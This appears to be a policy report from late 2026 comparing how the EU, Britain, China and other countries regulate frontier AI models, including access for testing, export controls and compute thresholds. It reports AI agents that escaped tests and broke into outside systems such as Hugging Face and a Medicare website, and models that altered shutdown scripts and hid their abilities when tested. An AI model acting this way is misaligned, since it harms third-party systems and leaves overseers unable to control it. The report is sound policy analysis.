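The Commission would probably reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would apply to very little. But the companies could answer that it applies to further work on a model they have already released, such as an update.

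The reply is stronger for some models than for others. OpenAI's agent ran on two models, and the company described only one of them as unreleased. If the other was already on the European market, testing it was not an activity "prior to" release. Anthropic's cases also involved different models, some closer to release than others, so the Commission might have to determine whether each model was already on the market on the day it broke in.

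The Commission could also argue that the Act covers a model its developer uses internally. The Act's duties normally don't apply to a model a company uses only in-house, provided the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. According to the Commission's questions and answers, systemic-risk models don't get this exception. Apollo Research likewise argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, for example to write its own code, but accepts that experiments and training before any deployment fall outside the Act. The argument would therefore help the Commission only if the company had already deployed the model internally.

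The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover real-world testing. But the Act's rules on such testing are mostly about trials of high-risk systems with a written plan and safeguards, so they don't fit well with an accidental attack on a company that the model's developer believed to be imaginary.

The companies probably have the better argument when an unreleased model escaped from a test and nobody was using it for anything else. This result is unsatisfactory because a break-in does the victim the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The Commission has a stronger case if the break-ins reveal weaknesses that also affect released models, such as poor monitoring or a risk assessment that didn't consider escape. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers about those models, so it may learn the facts even if it can't punish the break-in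 itself.

### Did having a law make Europe faster?

The Commission was much slower than the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict two models about a day after Amazon's warning. The Commission confirmed its first information requests 80 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and it may take five months or more to open formal proceedings. The law caused only part of this delay. Officials first tried to get the information voluntarily, and they had few staff. They also had to consider President Trump, who had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

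Still, Europe moved faster than it could have without the Act. The US Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports on 9 October, the same day Virkkunen described the European requests, but named no penalty. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover for refusing to answer. Congress has not yet given any American agency a comparable power over frontier models.

Amending the Act is slow but can take less than a year. The omnibus took eight months, while the original Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force. The omnibus had a fixed deadline and mostly gave companies more time, so a proposal to add duties would probably meet more resistance. The Commission can change its own procedural rules faster, and took about four months to turn the March draft into law. But it can't use those rules to narrow an exemption that Parliament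 and the Council wrote into the Act.

The research exemption shows that an amendment can be badly timed. The omnibus changed several paragraphs of Article 2 but left the exemption in paragraph 8 alone. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the EU's Court of Justice sides with the companies, legislators will have to amend the law again to close the gap. Even if they took only eight months, as they did with the omnibus, the length of task AI models can complete would more than quadruple in that time, according to METR's latest estimate of the pace of progress.

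## Why does Britain test frontier models without a law that requires it?

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. AISI tests frontier models before release because their developers agree to it, and ministers have repeatedly delayed the law that would require developers to submit them. In September 2026 this arrangement broke down for a few weeks, after the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

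### From Bletchley to Burnham

AISI grew out of a meeting at Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, but argued against rushing to regulate. His government had instead encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

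The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto went further, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Labour won the election that July under Keir Starmer. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, the new government promised to seek legislation for these companies but did not list a bill. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants AISI to become a regulator, notes that ministers also promised to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory and to turn AISI into a statutory body. Officials began drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

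The bill never appeared. In early 2025 ministers reportedly delayed it to align with the new Trump administration, and later they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. AISI took its present name on 14 February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. It continued to test models, as CAISI did after it was renamed.

Mythos alarmed ministers, but they did not revive the bill. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. The King's Speech of 13 May still contained no AI bill. One likely reason is that the voluntary system had just worked, since AISI had tested Mythos Preview early and published the results. In June a minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides AISI had been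 able to use both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Carnegie Endowment reported that Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in the week of 23 July. OpenAI admitted the same week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In a September letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of its science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

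Narayan's position had barely changed since the summer. On 8 July, while Starmer was still prime minister, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI already had early access to the main models of leading developers (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

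### What AISI can do without legal powers

The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the science department, so it has no statute of its own. It can't demand models or documents, or delay a launch.

Britain negotiates access with each developer, sometimes under a written agreement such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download or buy. In a recent study of cyber tasks, it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers control only access before a public launch and access beyond what ordinary customers get. But early access matters most, because a company can still fix what the testers find.

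The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its first published tests in April 2024 on models that were already public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. AISI has since added harder cyber tests, experiments on persuasion, and studies of whether models can tell when they are being tested.

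AISI passes its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. AISI's testers were still working on a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when Anthropic launched the model, and the company had no obligation to wait.

Ministers hear from AISI directly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Starmer on AI. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter about growing risks, and he had the institute publish it the next day. The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That same day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI.

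Other MPs have found AISI harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting in July and complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm one. AISI gave evidence in public on 13 October, after the committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

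### The American request

In early September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

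If so, the policy had not previously kept AISI out, because AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. American officials may have gone first in those cases too and still left AISI enough time, but in September they did not leave enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Executive Order 14409 strengthens the US government's claim to assess a model before anyone else.

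| Model | Launch | Did AISI have it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026, to selected US organisations | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes |

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute had not received Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. The evidence is thinner for the models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that AISI would not get them early, but neither company confirmed this. AISI could test those models once they were on sale, but not Mythos 5.1, which British organisations could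 not use at all.

The timing limited the damage, because AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations until about the start of October and could not have run its full set of tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of September anyway.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped the request, and Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The *Telegraph* credited his lobbying, but *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work, but the administration did not explain it. In December AISI described a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which suggests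 that at least Anthropic resumed sharing. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Would a legal right of access have helped?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The MPs argue that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. They also want a power to stop dangerous deployments. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords had also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

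Events in the autumn confirmed the committee's point that access isn't guaranteed, but Britain would probably not have obtained Mythos 5.1 even with a law. A duty to submit any model sold in Britain would not have covered it, because an American company held the model in the United States and did not offer it to anyone in Britain. The committee itself points out that most developers of the most advanced models are outside British jurisdiction.

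Such a duty might have worked for the models of 22 September, because the White House had only made a request, which a company can more easily turn down if complying would break another country's law. The companies could also have satisfied both governments by launching later in Britain. If the White House had turned its request into an export order, as the Commerce Department did in June, a British statute would have helped little.

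Opponents of mandatory testing worry that it would damage the goodwill AISI depends on. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to require engineers to explain the model's odd behaviour or share an unfinished version. Companies that face fines tend to let their lawyers decide what to share. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow, because its work keeps Britain informed about what American and Chinese developers are building.

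Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, similarly argues that regulation delays British access to models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures support her argument only weakly. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its delays must have other causes, and the gap of four percentage points reflects every difference between the British and EU markets, not only regulation. Still, the figures show that developers are willing to release models later in some countries than in others.

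AISI lost access in the autumn even though it had not compelled any company, which weakens the argument about goodwill. Its access depends on Washington as well as the companies, so Britain can't protect it just by declining to regulate. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed Europe's Code of Practice although they face fines under the AI Act, so legal duties don't automatically end cooperation. But AISI regained access through goodwill 17 days after Politico's report, much faster than it would have through a court case. It had also received early access to Mythos Preview through goodwill in April.

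Britain could legislate for requirements it can enforce and negotiate for the earliest access to models. A law could require developers to report incidents that affect Britain and to submit models for testing before selling them there. It would have most force over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would not guarantee access to a model like Mythos 5.1, but it would give AISI a minimum level of access that didn't depend on a minister's lobbying.

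### The position in December 2026

On 19 October ministers proposed one power of this kind in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the power as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith describes a much broader discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She complains that ministers introduced the amendment so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it, which is a reasonable objection to a power this wide.

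By her account, a developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. This would usually happen after the model's release. The power might cover a new model if its developer already supplied essential services, but it isn't a general right to test models before launch.

The bill had still not passed on 30 November, when Burnham set out his own plans. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. The bill will require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty falls mainly on the victims of attacks, so it would not have made OpenAI or Anthropic report their models' break-ins.

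Burnham proposed an international agreement for developers, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its principles, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He announced no AI bill, so Labour has yet to deliver the binding regulation it promised in 2024. The compact would need American support, and Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves.

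## How have China, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia responded?

China's leading AI developers are only months behind the American ones, so its government can regulate some very capable models directly. South Korea, Japan, India and Australia depend mostly on foreign companies' models. South Korea's duties for developers of the largest models took effect in January 2026, three months before the Mythos announcement. Japan and India preferred cooperation and guidance. Australia decided against a dedicated AI law in 2025 but now plans one for 2027. An OpenAI agent's hack of a Medicare website has strengthened the government's case for the law.

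### How China registers and tests AI services

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies and rely on general cybersecurity and data laws for the rest. Only some of these rules concern safety in the sense of cyber attacks, weapons or loss of control.

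| Measure | Main subject | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration of public AI services, since 2023 | Content | Binding |
| Labels on AI-generated material, since September 2025 | Content | Binding |
| Policy opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Safety and industrial growth | Guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Safety | Guidance |
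| Supreme People's Court opinion on harm from AI, autumn 2026 | Liability | Guides judges |
| Controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Trade | Draft, but some transfers already need advance registration |

Registration applies to services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most chatbots. A company tests its own model and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, whose officials can run further tests. The technical standard for these tests requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer at least 95% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, so a developer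 can't pass by making its model avoid these subjects.

The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The tests measure the content of a model's answers, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos could pass them. They also apply to registered services, so they don't cover a person who downloads a model's weights and runs it at home.

### Loss of control in the 2025 framework

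China's thinking about other dangers appears mostly in guidance from TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety. On 15 September 2025, it published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework with China's computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework does not bind companies. But the CAC guided the work, and Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories took part, so the framework is good evidence of what worried influential Chinese experts.

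The new version discussed loss of control in more depth and recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed excluding sensitive material on them from training data. It was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, including the risk that criminals would use them to train malicious ones. To address flaws that spread from open models, it proposed only more thorough assessment, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

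Chinese guidance can turn into rules quickly. Within four months of publishing the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. The labelling example is only weak evidence that rules on loss of control over AI will follow as fast, because the aim of controlling political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules.

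### China's response to Mythos and the break-ins

Chinese officials had a particular reason to fear Mythos, because an American company built it and Chinese organisations couldn't use it to find their own weaknesses. In early July, sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said China needed its own equivalent of Mythos. His company sells cybersecurity to the government, so he would benefit if officials agreed.

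The public measures that followed were less clearly a response to Mythos. On 8 May, three government bodies issued policy opinions on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as China's first systematic attempt to govern agents in their own right. The opinions came only a month after Mythos was announced, so officials must have begun drafting them before the announcement.

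In July, a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration standard. This suggests it is more an improvement on existing tests than a new test of models' hacking ability, although it will include attempts to jailbreak them.

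TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, was the clearest response to the summer's events. It describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities after recognising a test, and escaped a test environment to break into real outside systems. It names no company, but the last example closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. A long appendix covers how to manage agents.

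The stated first priority of the framework, China's main AI safety document, is still to promote innovation. The framework also covers trade, listing foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk.

An opinion from the Supreme People's Court may have more legal effect than the framework. Under this guidance, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). The official commentary adds that as systems become more autonomous, their developers and providers owe more care relative to users. Their legal risk could therefore rise with capability without new legislation, though judges would assess their conduct only after someone had been harmed and sued.

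Chinese officials have mostly concentrated on enforcing content rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during the year, largely because of the labelling requirements. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws on Bloomberg, reports that planned standards would cover safety from development to deployment, but the government had not released a text or starting date by early November.

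### Will China restrict open models?

China's most capable developers often release their models' weights, so the country's choices affect everyone who downloads them. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for better measures against loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) takes this to mean that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two.

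Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because identity checks and surveillance would make it hard for them to reach many people, with or without AI. He thinks cyber attacks are more likely to prompt one. He cites a joint US and British assessment in July that found Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking, which may explain why officials had not yet intervened.

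That reason is getting weaker. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its new open-weight model M4 could find unknown flaws in widely used software, escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company left some capabilities out of the public version and offered them only to selected research institutions in China. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, presents these steps as the companies' own. They may be, but a Chinese developer is at least as likely as an American one to act on an official's private request, so outsiders can't tell how voluntary the steps were.

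### China's export proposal

The strongest new legal measure concerns exports. In the month before the July report, the Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested three tiers for open-source AI: a simple filing for basic tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models.

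On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other technologies would need an export licence.

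The draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Brazilian company could therefore keep sending questions to a model on a server in China, while the developer might need permission to install the same model in Brazil. By contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as an export in June.

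Worry about Mythos probably contributed to the proposal, since it came up in the same reporting as the July talks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because China was already trying to keep AI technology at home in April, when its state planner ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Export controls also do nothing to protect Chinese networks from an American model. The government describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

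The Commerce Ministry mentions preventing misuse as one aim, but the draft is poorly designed for that. It exempts technology that is already public and gives open-source exports a simplified licence, although an open release is the hardest kind to reverse. The simplified licence might still give officials a formal chance to examine a model before its weights leave the country.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. So in 2026 China gave companies new binding duties on content and trade, but it mainly changed its guidance on the dangers that made Mythos alarming.

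### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They send the results to the science ministry but do not need its approval before releasing a model. Large foreign developers with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

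These duties are legally binding and were not a response to Mythos, but the penalties for breaking them are small for now. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, and said it would investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Even the maximum fine is only about $20,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation, which would matter more than the fine to a company that wanted to keep its Korean customers.

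### Cooperation in Japan and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, asks companies to make an effort to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. In December 2025 the government adopted a basic plan and guidelines under the Act, neither of which carries penalties.

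In an early case, in January 2026, Japanese officials asked Elon Musk's X to improve its safeguards after users of Grok, the platform's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people. A minister warned that legal measures were possible. Such a request can work on a company with many Japanese customers and a reputation to protect, but it would be less useful against a developer that declined to share a model. The Act changed Japan's stance and gave companies a duty, but officials cannot penalise companies that fail to meet it.

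India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that favoured existing laws and voluntary commitments over a new AI law and proposed a national database of AI incidents. India made binding changes in February 2026, when it amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated content and to give platforms three hours, instead of 36, to obey an official removal order. On frontier safety, the guidelines changed only the government's stance. India's existing duty to report cyber incidents still falls on the victims, not on AI developers.

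When the US export order cut off users in June, India, Japan and Australia had no law that could have restored their access. In early July, Mythos 5 was still available only to some American organisations.

### The Australian Medicare case

Australia had moved away from binding rules before Mythos. Its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics.

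Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare site, which Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

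The Prime Minister's office learned of the attack about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the attack, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed the email after almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know until nine days after it was sent.

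A law requiring developers to tell victims promptly could have removed most of the 29 days. The government could shorten the last nine days itself by giving developers a direct contact and having agencies pass on warnings faster. Neither change would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the attack.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the incident in late September, and experts quickly called for regulation, according to The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Developers' duties therefore had not changed by early December, although Australia had changed its stance and its own procedures.

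### What can governments do when the developers are abroad?

Bargaining with developers for access is the fastest way for a government to learn about a new model, as Britain's AISI showed with Mythos Preview. It is also the least dependable, because the US government can interrupt it. Countries with less testing expertise than Britain have less to offer developers in return. Access to a finished model also would not have helped Australia anticipate the Medicare attack, which involved an internal agent with fewer safeguards.

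A country that hardens its own systems is better protected against AI attacks, whoever built the model. If Services Australia had found and fixed the flaw in its website first, OpenAI's agent could not have used it. But the best model for finding such flaws may be one the country isn't allowed to use. Defenders anywhere can instead download open-weight models, which AISI found trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and use them to search their own software. They would still be months behind an attacker with the best closed model, and would often be relying on Chinese developers, whose government is considering limits of its own.

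Rules on selling AI products in a country create enforceable duties, but only for developers that want to sell there. South Korea's small fines give it much less leverage than the European Union has. A rule about products on sale would also not have covered the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using internally. Australia's planned law would need to cover harm to Australian systems wherever the company runs the model. Officials would still have trouble enforcing it against a company with no staff or assets in Australia.

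Shared testing is cheaper than building a large institute. Japan, South Korea and Australia belong to an international network of government testing bodies, which began work in 2024 and also includes Britain and the United States. Its members have compared methods and run joint tests, including in different languages. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download. The network gives smaller countries expertise and a second opinion, but it doesn't give them the right to see a model before its release.

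These options work best together, but Australia can start fixing security flaws in its websites without waiting for Parliament or a developer's consent. That would be worth doing even if no AI agent ever attacked the sites again, because human hackers could use the same flaws.

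## Can a legal threshold keep up with improving models?

Australia's planned AI law will have to specify which models it covers, and a fixed numerical threshold would soon go out of date. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all set thresholds for the amount of computing used to train a model. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, but none of the four appears to have changed its threshold by early December 2026.

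### Why laws count operations

A law covering all AI models would burden the developers of thousands of harmless ones, but if it applied only to "dangerous" models, it would leave companies unsure which models it covered. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal think tank's comments to California's expert group, argues that thresholds help keep policy proportionate and narrow.

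Companies also need to know whether a law will cover a model before they spend months training it. They can't test the model at that point, but they know roughly how much computing they plan to use. More computing generally makes a model more capable, so governments use it as a stand-in for capability and risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ operations as the standard that has emerged.

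California and New York both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, but the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

South Korea's safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a figure set by the law's Enforcement Decree, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government can therefore change it without a new act of the National Assembly. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the model must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, significant harm to life, safety or basic rights. Because all three conditions must hold, a dangerous model trained with less computing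 is exempt. The EU avoids this problem through its power to designate models.

### How to estimate the count

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For most language models, a good estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is there because each parameter takes about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. An imaginary model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

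The developer can check this figure against its hardware. Suppose it used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ran them at 40% of their top speed for 70 days. That also comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and other material changes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, has the same wording. A company that used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training run and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning would therefore have a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold.

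Outsiders can rarely do these calculations because developers seldom publish the numbers. Regulators also start from the developers' figures. The European Commission says developers must notify it once they know that a model they are working on will rank among the most advanced.

### A worked example

Suppose training a model with a certain hacking ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. After three years it would take 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A developer could then train such a model while staying below all of these thresholds.

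The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that study's estimate as a 2.83-fold reduction each year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gives a much higher best guess of around tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

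| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | Time until the ability needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Estimates of how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of a given capability vary widely because developers rarely disclose training compute and models outgrow the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but called its method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure near the top of the range of estimates, while Bengio and colleagues give only two- to sixfold.

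The true rate could be higher or lower than Ho's guess. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that work better in larger training runs. If so, the computing needed for a fixed ability may fall more slowly than estimated. But METR found in November that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so Ho's February guess may already be too low.

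Lawmakers don't need the exact rate to see the problem. Even if the compute needed for the ability in the example halved each year, it would fall below the 10²⁶ thresholds almost immediately. It would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over three years, about as long as the EU took to pass the AI Act.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performed 10¹⁴ operations per second would do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the compute needed for the ability in the example fell tenfold each year, a year of training on that card would be enough after about four and a half years, or after about nine and a half if it fell threefold each year. Training on one card would be harder than this calculation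 suggests, because the card has little memory and efficiency gains may be smaller in small training runs.

### Computing after training

A model also uses computing power during inference, when it answers questions. Using more can improve its results, because it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. AISI saw this in Mythos Preview, which was still improving when it reached the token limit.

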